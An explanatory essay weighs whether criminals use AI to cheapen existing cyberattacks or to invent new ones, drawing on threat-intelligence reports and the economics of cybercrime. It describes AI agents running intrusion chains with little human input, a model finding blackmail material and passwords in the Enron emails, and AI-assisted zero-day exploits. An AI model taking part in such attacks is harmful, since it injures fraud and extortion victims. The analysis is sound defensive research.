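# Do criminals use AI mainly to make existing attacks cheaper, or to create new ones?

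## What the claim says and what would count as a new attack

Cybercrime is crime that targets or uses computer systems. Examples include stealing customer records, locking a company out of its own files, and tricking someone into making a bank transfer. Criminals and state-backed hackers now have access to language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write prose and code on request. The companies that sell these models look for misuse, close the accounts involved, and publish their findings in threat-intelligence reports.

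Many of those reports conclude that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and seldom produces new ones. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviews operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It lists stolen passwords, unpatched machines and phishing, reports no entirely novel technique, and concludes that AI has changed the economics of attacks.

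If attackers mostly use AI to repeat known attacks faster, then installing updates and requiring a second login check remain the right defences, but they need to happen sooner and in more places. The claim also affects which dangerous abilities AI developers test for first before releasing a new model. Developers who accept it have reason to look closely at large-scale routine fraud and break-ins, while those who reject it will probably start with the ability to find unknown software flaws.

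### How profit-seeking cybercrime works

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and broke into networks with them, in a culture that valued experimentation. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), some of them then began to sell their tools. The tools were hard to use, so a trade in customer support grew up around them, and eventually it paid better to rent out the tool together with the labour of running it. This led to cybercrime-as-a-service, a market in which criminals rent or buy tools, access and labour from specialists.

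Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can sell back the key, depends heavily on this market. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes the trade. One criminal rents a "stealer", a program that copies saved passwords from infected computers, for hundreds to thousands of dollars a month, and sells the passwords on a marketplace, typically for under $100 each. An initial access broker buys them in bulk, checks which work, estimates the size of the businesses they belong to and resells the best for thousands of dollars. The buyer, known as an affiliate, carries out the attack with ransomware from another group, which also runs a website for publishing the files of victims who refuse to pay. The ransomware group used to take about 45% of the ransom, until competition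 pushed its share down.

Few of these criminals pick a victim in advance. They gain access wherever they can and decide afterwards which victims to pursue, because most victims never pay and a single company is rarely worth the effort.

After the ransom, criminals have to cash out, which means turning stolen data, access or payments into money they can keep. This step has its own specialists. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), one laundering service, Cryptomixer, handled more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin between 2016 and November 2025, when police shut it down. Money trouble can also stop a gang that has no technical problems. The group behind the Conti ransomware disbanded for a time in 2022 after its leader apparently left with most of the payroll. Better malware does not remove the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out, which Hughes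 and colleagues count among the main barriers to growth for criminal businesses.

An attack chain is the series of steps from choosing a target to taking data or money. Security analysts describe the technical steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It has 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or avoiding detection. Under each tactic it lists techniques, the known ways of achieving that aim.

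Attackers get in by fooling people or by exploiting software. Phishing is sending a message that imitates a trusted sender to obtain a password, a payment or a click. Spear phishing is tailored to one person, and it has always cost more because somebody had to research the target. Malware is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on.

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. Once a fix is published, the flaw is called an N-day, and attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the fix. NCSC and NCA found that a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) generally circulated on criminal forums within a week of the fix. In one worldwide count in June 2023, about a tenth of Microsoft Exchange mail servers still lacked a fix released that February. Most criminals therefore had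 no need to pay for zero-days, though the extortion group Cl0p had reportedly used them in three products by 2023.

ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, attributed 60.4% of the unauthorised access it recorded in 2025 to attackers exploiting flaws. That figure includes both zero-days and N-days, so it does not show how much of the activity was new in any sense.

Criminals use language models in two forms. A chatbot answers questions and writes text or code that a person then uses. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished, so an agent can carry out several consecutive steps of the attack chain by itself.

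### Four kinds of AI-assisted attack

Attacks that involve AI fall into four categories.

- A cheaper attack is a familiar attack on the usual victims, done with less labour, time or money.
- A wider attack is a familiar attack that now reaches victims who were not worth attacking before, or that people now run who could not run it before.
- A new method is a technique, or an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, that did not exist before the attack.
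- A new kind of crime is an offence that could not exist without AI systems, as tool or as target.

The definitions are easy to state and harder to apply, because "new" can describe the technique, the specific flaw, the victim or the attacker.

| Case | Technique | Flaw | Victim | Attacker | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known scam translated into forty languages | Old | None | New | Usual | Wider attack |
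| Novice running a known intrusion | Old | Known | Usual | New | Wider attack |
| Unknown flaw of a familiar type | Old | New | Usual | Usual | New method |
| Cloned voice in an old fraud | New at first use | None | Usual | Usual | New method once, then cheaper or wider |

The translated scam counts as a wider attack only if the gang could not reach those victims before. If it already employed forty translators, AI has just reduced its wage costs. Hughes and colleagues observe that shared language still shapes cybercrime markets, so good translation could help gangs reach victims and recruits elsewhere.

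Novices raise a similar difficulty, since they were attacking companies before language models could help them. The British minister who introduced the 2023 white paper wrote that ransomware-as-a-service had already removed the need for advanced computing knowledge. AI has widened the pool of attackers only where a beginner can now do something he could not have done with a rented service. Anthropic describes a possible example, a lone French-speaking hacktivist who got inside at least 14 of 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers in the spring of 2026. The company judges that, a year earlier, sustaining such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators.

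The same hacktivist also used an exploit that is hard to classify. He attacked at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The flaw was a race condition, a long-known type of bug in which the outcome depends on the timing of two operations. Separately, a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic can still say that it saw no entirely novel technique, because breaking in through a race condition is old. The reason to count such an exploit as a new method is that no fix existed, so an owner who had installed every available update could still have lost control of his website.

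People have always found new flaws of old types, and it is fair to say that AI only makes the search for them cheaper. But the attack that follows is more than a cheaper version of an old one, because no update would have stopped it.

Sources classify cloned voices differently. *STRIKE* (2026), a taxonomy of cybercrime, lists fraud with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) as an emerging challenge and phishing as a traditional threat. Europol treats AI-assisted impersonation of bank staff or police as a more convincing version of existing fraud. Impersonation is far older than AI, so using a cloned voice is not a new kind of crime. It was a new method when criminals first used it, because until then a familiar voice was decent evidence of who was calling. The method is no longer new, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites 2024 research on openly available tools that need only minutes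 of recorded speech.

The best candidate for a new kind of crime is the theft of a company's access keys to an AI service, which lets attackers run their own work at the victim's expense. A sceptic could still call this ordinary credential theft with a different reward.

One possible test of whether an attack is new is whether the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue has an entry for its technique. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, applied the catalogue to 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted it. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because the researchers chose accounts they knew enough about to map, so behaviour that was hard to describe was less likely to be included. The entries are also broad. For example, the one for exploiting remote services covers both known and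 unknown flaws.

Guru and colleagues found that the catalogue has no entry for an agent that runs the attack chain by itself and decides what to do next. They gave their maximum risk score to a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated medium-risk. The campaign differed from those accounts because an agent linked the steps together. By the four definitions, this is a cheaper or a wider attack unless the linking itself counts as a technique. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to extend the catalogue. If MITRE adds an entry for such agents, the next campaign of this kind will be classified as familiar.

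### Uplift, and the alternative to AI

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the other means available. Anthropic assesses it by speed, scale and depth. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the chance that an attack succeeds, the number of attacks and the ability to take on better-defended targets. Both approaches require an estimate of what the same attacker would have done without AI.

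The answer can change greatly depending on what AI is compared with. A scammer might defraud nobody unaided, 12 people a month with a bought phishing kit, and 20 with a language model. The model's uplift is then 20 victims a month compared with his unaided skill, but eight compared with the kit, which he could have had anyway.

Without AI, criminals can get technical knowledge from a search engine or a forum. Hughes and colleagues found that AI was mostly replacing pasted code, error checking and cheat sheets in the criminal underground, which suggests it offers convenience more than a new ability.

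Bought tools are a stronger rival. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of services that disguise malware, reviews earlier evidence that ready-made criminal services substantially lower the technical barrier. Even with mediocre results, one service for disguising Android apps earned an estimated $5,100 to $61,160 in six months. AI can save almost nothing on tasks that were already nearly free, such as sending spam. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) cites a price of $100 to $500 for sending a million spam emails, at most a twentieth of a cent each. The savings could come from writing a different message for each recipient and answering the replies. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a similar argument about intrusions, where an agent can study each victim's files and adapt the attack to them.

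Hired labour is the hardest alternative to judge. *Entanglement* (2022) describes criminal groups recruiting ordinary IT workers, some of whom may not know what their work is for. It also discusses two studies that found surprisingly few specialised services on underground forums. Researchers on one of the studies suspected that criminals struggle to outsource the critical parts of their work. If so, AI supplies labour that criminals could not easily hire, and uplift is larger than the price lists imply. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly assumes that the need for skilled people used to limit the number of attacks.

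How much uplift AI gives an attacker depends on what it is compared with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* repeats a 2024 research finding that AI agents could break into some websites for about $10 an attempt, roughly an eighth of the cost of a human expert. That is a large uplift over hiring an expert, but none over using a free script that finds the same flaw.

### Evidence that would count against the claim

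The claim is about what criminals mainly use AI for, so a single new attack cannot refute it. The WordPress exploit shows that criminals have used AI to create a new attack, but it is weak evidence about their main use of AI. The claim would be in doubt if AI-built exploits for unknown flaws became routine among profit-seeking criminals, who have mostly managed without them, or if offences that need AI came to account for a large part of total losses. In either case, there would also have to be evidence that the attackers could not have done the same without AI.

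Threat-intelligence reports are an uneven test of the claim. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases to report, and familiar techniques appear even in these, which supports the claim. But only one case, the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved the company's most capable model families, Fable and Mythos, so the cases don't show what criminals could do with those models.

The claim could also be true without being reassuring. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported ENISA's warning in November that AI is shortening the time to exploitation. If attackers have a working exploit before a hospital or town council can install the fix, an N-day does the same damage there as a zero-day would. The attack uses only old techniques, but the standard advice to keep software up to date comes too late.

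The other half of the claim, that AI makes attacks cheaper, would also fail for any group of criminals who do no better with a language model than with the scripts they already had. Hughes and colleagues report that this is largely true of low-skilled forum users. If AI lowered costs for some attackers but not others, that would still fit the word "mainly", but it would matter a great deal which attackers benefited.

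## The economics of attacking

A criminal who attacks for money has to earn more than he spends, and AI can change what an attack costs, how often it works and how much it brings in. Researchers worked out most of the relevant economics before language models existed, and their results explain why criminals have largely kept to old methods. More recently, a group of AI and security researchers used similar reasoning to argue that AI will lead to new methods.

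### When an attack pays

Take an attacker who is deciding whether to send one person a scam message. Let p be the chance that the message works, v the money he makes if it does, and c the cost of attacking that person. The message is worth sending if

p·v − c > 0

A campaign against N people has a further cost, F, which the attacker pays once to develop the method, however many people he then attacks with it. F might cover finding a software flaw, or writing and testing malware. The profit from the campaign is

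profit = N(p·v − c) − F

Suppose that one message in 500 works (p = 0.2%) and each success brings in $500, so the average message earns $1. These figures are invented, though experimenters have since measured real ones for phishing. If a gang member researches each recipient and writes each message by hand, at a cost of $5, the gang loses $4 per message. If a language model does the same work for $0.05, the gang gains $0.95 per message, or $19,000 from 20,000 people. The scam is old, so F is zero. But at $5 a message nobody would have written to these people at all, so the model makes the attack wider as well as cheaper.

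Now suppose the gang thinks of a trick that nobody has used before and that would triple the success rate to 0.6%. The average message would earn $3, and the campaign would make $59,000 before F, the cost of developing the trick. The gang could make $19,000 without the trick, so it is worth developing only if F is below $40,000. If the trick has only a one in three chance of working, the limit falls to about $13,300.

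A gang that still wrote by hand would gain nothing from the trick, because it would lose $2 on every message even at the higher success rate. The new method is worth up to $40,000 because messages are cheap. So a fall in c can encourage new methods as well as more of the old ones.

A limit on how many payments a gang can receive can remove most of this gain. In 20,000 messages, the old scam finds 40 victims and the new one 120. Suppose, though, that the gang has only enough bank accounts to receive 25 payments before the banks shut them, so it stops after 25 successes. The old scam needs 12,500 messages to reach that limit, which cost $625, and the new one needs about 4,167, which cost about $208. The gang collects $12,500 either way, so the new scam adds only about $417 in profit, too little for almost anyone to spend weeks developing it.

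### Why most possible attacks never happen

Many people are careless about security and come to no harm. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why. They cited a survey in which 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and estimates that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

Two billion internet users cannot each have a determined personal enemy who will find and use their weakest point. Security advice often assumes such an attacker, which is reasonable only for people who have one. Florêncio and Herley therefore modelled a crowd of attackers facing a crowd of users, in which each attacker picks one method and tries it on as many people as possible. The model calculates his expected gain by multiplying the chance of success by the money gained for each person he attacks,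 adding these up, multiplying the total by the chance that the bank does not stop the fraud, and subtracting the cost of reaching everyone. A method that would certainly work on some people can still lose money, because the attacker also pays to reach everyone on whom it fails.

In their example, 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If 100 other attackers try the same attack, they all get into the same account and have to share the money in it. People with bad passwords are therefore safe as long as they choose them in different ways.

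The percentages in this example are made up, and the paper relies on other people's surveys of users because there is little data from criminals themselves. The example still helps identify which parts of the calculation AI changes. Florêncio and Herley thought it clearly impractical for a criminal to read through a thousand hijacked Facebook accounts for clues to the owners' bank usernames. A language model can do that sort of reading. If it could discover the dog's name and the username for 10% of people instead of 1%, the attacker would get into one account in 10,000. But AI would not make more people use their dog's name or weaken the bank's fraud checks. And if the method became easy, more attackers would share the proceeds.

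*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines how attackers find the right victims. An attacker usually cannot tell in advance who will pay, and each failed attempt costs him something. Herley showed that attacking everybody is profitable only if the share of people who would pay exceeds C/(G + C), where C is the cost of a failed attempt and G is the net gain from a successful one. This is the same condition as p·v > c. In the example above, more than one recipient in 100 would have to pay when a message costs $5, but only more than one in 10,000 when it costs five cents.

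When likely victims are rare, the attacker has to be very selective and skips many people who would have paid. Herley calculated that if such people become ten times rarer, the number of victims he finds can fall a thousandfold.

This is his explanation for the absurd emails about West African fortunes. Sending them costs almost nothing. The expense begins when somebody replies, because a person then has to keep up a long exchange, and anyone who becomes suspicious halfway has wasted the scammer's time. A ridiculous story puts off nearly everybody except the most gullible. On one website that collected scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% named a different West African country, at a time when Google already suggested "Nigerian scam" to anyone who typed the country's name. The tally fits the explanation but does not prove it, because it doesn't compare what different stories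 earned.

If a language model can carry on the correspondence, doubtful recipients take up much less of a scammer's time, so the scammer has less reason to drive them away. Herley's argument then implies that scam emails should become more plausible, and that people who used to be too sceptical to be worth the trouble should start to lose money. The spelling may improve too, but that would happen even if Herley were wrong about why scammers say they are from Nigeria.

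Cheap attempts also help criminals who have little money. Herley gives the example of an attacker with $10,000 who pays $20 an attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries on average. He has about a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds a victim, even if the attack would be very profitable in the long run. At 20 cents an attempt, he could afford 50,000 tries and would almost certainly find some victims. By making attempts cheaper, AI could bring people into a kind of crime that only well-funded groups could risk before.

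### Why attackers keep old exploits

The fixed cost F matters most in attacks on software, where somebody has to build a working exploit before anyone can use it. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) studies when an attacker who already has one exploit will bother to get another. It covers mass attackers, who target many machines, and leaves out specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets.

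An old exploit costs almost nothing to keep using. It earns less each month as owners install the fix, but the attacker loses nothing by waiting until the income has fallen far enough to justify the expense of a replacement. Allodi and colleagues derived the best time to switch:

T\* = (1/δ) · ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · Δθ · N ]

C is the cost of the new exploit and r is the revenue from an infected machine, so C/r is roughly the number of infected machines needed to pay for the exploit. N is the number of machines the attacker targets, Δθ is the extra share of them that the new exploit would reach, λ is the rate at which owners install fixes, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer to switch if the new exploit is expensive, and switches sooner if it would reach many more machines.

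A second exploit for the same version of a program gives an attacker access to no additional machines, so Δθ is zero. The researchers therefore expected mass attackers to use only one exploit per software version, prefer easily exploited flaws, and adopt new exploits slowly.

They tested this on Symantec's records of more than a million computers and two million attack signatures (the patterns its security software uses to recognise attacks), with up to three years of history for each computer. Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common pattern in every type of software. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than a repeat of the old one only after about 800 days. The results for server software were mixed. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), an earlier paper by two of the researchers, Allodi and Massacci, found that an exploit lasted about two years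 before another replaced it.

These are the best data on the question among the economic studies, but the researchers collected them in July 2013. They also come from one company's customers and include only attacks that its software recognised, so an exploit for an unknown flaw could easily have gone unrecorded. Mass attackers mostly buy or rent exploits from a shared supply, which spreads F over many customers. By 2023 exploits were circulating quickly on criminal forums, which suggests that this market had made new ones easier to get before language models could have helped much.

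As C falls towards zero, attackers lose their reason to wait. Allodi and colleagues point out that the attacker then becomes the "all-powerful" one of traditional security theory, who may use a new exploit at any time, even if it reaches few extra machines. They did not write about language models, but a tool that writes exploits cheaply would lower C. ENISA's warning that AI is shortening the time to exploitation is consistent with the early stages of such a shift. It does not settle the matter, because criminals who build exploits faster for published flaws are still using known flaws.

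### Start-ups without investors

Profit per message is only part of running a criminal business. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, a 2021 conference paper, treated cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship and used case studies to work out why some crimes grow into large industries and others remain small. Hughes and colleagues set out the framework as six stages:

1. Some preconditions have to exist before the crime can start.
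2. Newcomers have to overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill or of particular resources.
3. Those who get in compete to find a way to operate on a larger scale.
4. Bottlenecks slow the growth.
5. The crime can grow only while defenders are absent or ineffective.
6. Competition and exhausted resources eventually limit its size.

AI seems most likely to help criminals with entry and scale, since a model can supply some missing skill and write thousands of messages. It may also help them against defenders, who often recognise mass scams by their repeated wording. It is less likely to help with bottlenecks and limits. Hughes and colleagues expect, for instance, that greater automation of ransomware would quickly lead gangs to compete over the same infected machines and payment services. On this view, an AI-assisted crime grows until it reaches the next obstacle, which may have nothing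 to do with technology.

Because the framework comes from case studies, it helps locate an obstacle but does not estimate its size. For example, it cannot show whether a tenfold fall in the cost of messages would increase fraud by 5% or 500%.

F is a bigger problem for criminals than for ordinary companies. Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security researchers' blog, pointed out in 2021 that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits.

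In the worked example, a new method that costs $30,000 to develop is worth developing because it adds $40,000. But a gang that makes $19,000 per campaign would have to save most of what it made from two campaigns to afford it. If AI cut F to $10,000, one campaign would pay for the method and leave $9,000. A fall in F could therefore matter more to criminals than to a company that can borrow.

Hughes and colleagues doubt that many criminals want to develop new methods. In their account, academics, security companies and governments discover almost all new classes of software flaw, while criminals are good at adapting existing technology and building a business around it. Complex techniques that work in a laboratory, such as the Rowhammer attack on memory chips, hardly appear in ordinary cybercrime. But this account rests partly on criminals' lack of research skills, which they can now get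 by paying to use a capable model.

### Getting the money out

The limit of 25 payments in the worked example represents a real difficulty. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) start from Federal Reserve Regulation E, an American banking rule which guarantees that consumers get their money back when someone steals their bank password. Banks need to be able to reverse transfers to enforce this guarantee, so a thief needs a way to make a transfer that they cannot reverse.

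A thief usually gets money out of a victim's account through a money mule, a person who receives the stolen money and passes it on, often without knowing where it came from. The thief sends the money to the mule, who forwards it in a form that nobody can trace or recall. When the victim complains, the bank reverses the first transfer, and the mule bears the loss. *Phishing and Money Mules* concludes that thieves are in effect stealing from their mules, and that recruiting mules is the bottleneck in online fraud. This would also explain why stolen passwords are so cheap, since there are far more of them than there are mules to empty the accounts.

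If that is right, an AI system that steals twice as many passwords mainly makes passwords cheaper. The argument is strongest for theft from bank accounts in countries with similar consumer protection. It is weaker when victims send the money themselves, as in ransomware, where they typically pay in cryptocurrency. Criminals still must launder the proceeds, through services such as Cryptomixer, but they do not need a new mule for every victim.

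A shortage of mules also changes which improvements are worth paying for. With only 25 payments available, tripling the success rate added $417, while doubling the average payment to $1,000 would add $12,500. A gang in this position should care much more about increasing the amount it takes from each victim than about reaching more people.

### How large cost cuts could produce new attacks

Getting more from each victim is a central idea in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities. They use a formula much like the one above: the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. They argue that attackers have had to choose between doing something crude to millions of people and something elaborate to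 a bank, because they could not afford to do something elaborate to millions. They think language models remove the need to choose. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, had made a similar distinction between attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims and those that take effort for each one.

One of their predictions is that after a break-in, attackers will use language models to read the victim's files and find what that victim would pay for. Ransomware locks files because almost everybody wants their files back, and earlier programs could not work out what else a particular victim might pay for. The researchers tested this on a public collection of half a million emails from employees of Enron, the American energy company. Without any hint about what to look for, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified an employee who was having an affair with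 a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. In a separate test, a language model found over 600 passwords, twice as many as a conventional tool. More than 95% of what the model flagged was correct, compared with just under 70% for the tool.

The models also worked nearly as well in other languages as in English. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords, less than a tenth of its English total. The language model's totals varied by about 6% across all the languages. Criminals would not have to write a new tool for each country, which makes people in smaller markets more attractive targets.

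Language models were not yet an economical way to search the emails in 2025. The conventional tool did it for $1.50, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, and running the search that uncovered the affair on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. The emails are also more than twenty years old, and people sent passwords by email more freely then. Carlini and colleagues said explicitly that their argument depended on prices continuing to fall. They had some reason to expect this, since GPT-4o mini was already more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and better at the password task.

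They also predicted that AI would end the protection that obscurity gives to software few people use. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper to develop than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular programs and left obscure ones alone, including many that are badly written. To test the prediction, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54. People checked the reports by hand and found that 19 were real, three of them serious.

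The model cost $270 to run, or $90 for each serious flaw it found. That excludes the time people spent checking, and no extension had more than 1,000 users to exploit. Carlini and colleagues judged that such attacks were probably not yet profitable, but they expected checking to become almost free once models could do it themselves. If the model cost a tenth as much to run and no human checking was needed, a serious flaw would cost $9 to find. The researchers wrote to the extensions' developers, but only one replied and fixed the problem.

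Some of these predictions support the view that AI creates new attacks more than others do. Blackmail is an old crime, so a model that blackmails ordinary people over their own emails is widening an existing attack, even if it feels unfamiliar to them. An exploit for an unknown flaw in an obscure program counts as a new method. The economic case for new methods therefore rests mainly on a fall in F, since a fall in c mostly favours wider attacks.

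In May 2025 the paper described language models as not yet good at finding unknown flaws in popular software. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report has since used Claude to find such flaws. If models can do this, F falls for widely used programs as well as obscure ones, and attacks on widely used programs are much more profitable.

Collecting the money remains difficult even in the researchers' own experiments. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet operated a web banking session and set up a $500 transfer for about $3 in computing costs. But the bank asks customers for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient, so a real thief would also have had to get past that check. If the bank stopped the transfer, the thief would lose $3 instead of making $497. Florêncio and Herley's general objection to easy attacks could also be raised against Carlini and colleagues: if any gang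 can have a model search the same extensions, many gangs will find the same flaws and divide the same small group of victims.

Cheap AI suits attackers particularly well, partly because they can tolerate language models' mistakes. A 10% error rate would be unacceptable in many businesses, but Carlini and colleagues note that it costs an attacker only about 10% of the takings.

### What each side predicts

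The older economic studies suggest that criminals will use AI to do more of what they already do, until they run short of victims or ways to get paid. Carlini and colleagues instead expect criminals' methods to change. Different evidence would support each view.

| What to look for | If the old constraints still hold | If large cost cuts change the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that profit-seeking criminals exploit | Few, and mostly published | Many, including unknown ones in little-used software |
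| Exploits used against one version of a program | Usually one | Several |
| When attackers adopt a new exploit | After fixes have made the old one unprofitable | While the old one still works |
| Extortion | The same threat to every victim | Threats based on each victim's own files |
| Where new techniques first appear | Research laboratories and state-backed groups | Criminal groups as well |
| Effect of more stolen passwords | Lower prices, and little more money stolen | Losses that grow with the number stolen |

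The number of exploits per software version is a particularly useful sign because Allodi and colleagues tested a definite prediction about it. If a mass attacker has only one exploit for a program, a company that cannot update the program can block that exploit and be fairly safe. But if AI makes further exploits nearly free to produce, blocking one will achieve little.

More scam messages, better writing and more attacks on small businesses would not help decide between the two views, because both sides expect them when attacks become cheaper. Tailored extortion would support Carlini and colleagues' economic argument, but it would still be an existing method used on more targets, so it would provide little evidence on whether AI creates new methods.

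Prices could show whether cash-out is the bottleneck. If it is, a large increase in AI-assisted theft should raise the share that mules and money launderers can demand, as thieves compete for their services, and make stolen passwords cheaper. If laundering fees stay the same while thefts multiply, either the bottleneck was less serious than Florêncio and Herley thought or criminals have found a way round it.

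Victims' descriptions are a poor guide to whether criminals are using AI to create new attacks. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observed that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, and attributed this to incentives to misrepresent ordinary events. A company that has lost its customers' records would rather blame a skilled attacker than its own failure to install an update. If companies can now blame AI, reports of new kinds of attack could rise even if criminals changed nothing.

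## What AI companies see in the accounts they ban

A hacked company often has only a vague idea of how the attacker worked. The company that supplied the attacker's language model may know much more, because it has a record of his requests and the model's responses. When it bans him, it can review that record and publish what it learns.

Since February 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published what it finds in the accounts it bans. Anthropic does the same, and so does Google, whose Threat Intelligence Group tracks criminals and state-backed hackers.

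### OpenAI's old playbooks

By October 2025 OpenAI had shut down and reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules. In the company's report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and get no new offensive ability from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes three hacking cases. In the first, a Russian-speaking malware developer used several accounts to write and fix programs that control other people's computers and steal their passwords. Some of his requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were routine tasks such as generating passwords in bulk. In the second, a group of Korean-language accounts each handled one kind of task. Their activity overlapped with a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI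 found no evidence that anyone had used its models to write the malware in that campaign.

The third group wrote in Chinese and mostly wanted phishing emails and help with faulty code. They were using AI to make existing attacks cheaper, and OpenAI judged that they were looking for "incremental efficiency". They adjusted the tone of their emails and added local terms, but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

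In the first case, OpenAI asked whether its models had given the attacker anything he could not have found in public sources. By that standard, a model that cut a month of reading to an afternoon would have contributed nothing new. The result is decent evidence that these attackers had no new methods, but it doesn't show how much labour they saved or whether they could have done the work without help.

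OpenAI has since published mostly on other subjects. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), from February, reports that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different points in one operation. The full version, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages sound more engaging and less foreign. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October, deal with influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion.

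The October cases also involved old methods. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operatives set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people to work for it, apparently without telling them who was behind it. These recruits, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

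OpenAI's general judgement on hacking is therefore older than Google's or Anthropic's, and it may no longer describe what attackers can do with newer models.

### Google's stronger language

Google can examine misuse of its own model, Gemini, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims, so it sometimes sees attackers who used another company's model. But in Mandiant's investigations, it has to work out from what the attackers left behind whether they used AI at all.

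In November 2025, a month after OpenAI reported no new capability, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase". Google wrote that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive and had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. This did not quite contradict OpenAI, which was describing what the people it had banned got from its models, whereas Google was describing programs that attackers had used in real operations.

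A program that queries a language model during an attack and acts on the answer can reasonably be called a new method, at least the first time it is used, although malware that rewrites itself is decades older than language models. The change matters to victims only if the program gets past defences that older malware did not.

In February 2026, Google's next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), again emphasised productivity gains, this time in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. It covered the last three months of 2025, which overlapped with the supposed new phase. The most likely explanation is that a few attackers were trying out unusual malware while most used AI for ordinary work.

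By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the "industrial-scale application" of language models by attackers. The same report contained Google's best evidence of a new attack, a zero-day exploit. Google's announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, described it as the first such exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

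A working exploit for an unknown flaw counts as a new method under the definitions used here. The plan to use it widely is notable because mass attackers used to wait until an old exploit stopped making money before they acquired another. But this is one exploit, Google only believes that AI helped create it, and the large attack may never have happened.

The clearest example in Google's September report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), is a campaign to collect passwords and access keys that took less than six hours. According to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026), the attackers gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions, and the system then planned, built and ran the operation with little manual input. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that the attackers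 were probably after money and compromised thousands of credentials.

Criminals have long collected passwords in bulk, so this was an existing kind of attack made cheaper. AI might also have put it within the attacker's reach, if he could not have built the system himself. Google generally favours the second interpretation, as summarised in the headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

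Some of the September findings are less dramatic. According to Mitchell, one China-linked group tried to use Gemini to design an automated tool for testing networks, and another experimented with a series of models to write exploits and phishing messages. Influence operators had become more productive at translation, writing and inventing false identities, but AI had not greatly expanded what they could do. Google had not seen anyone successfully run interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign.

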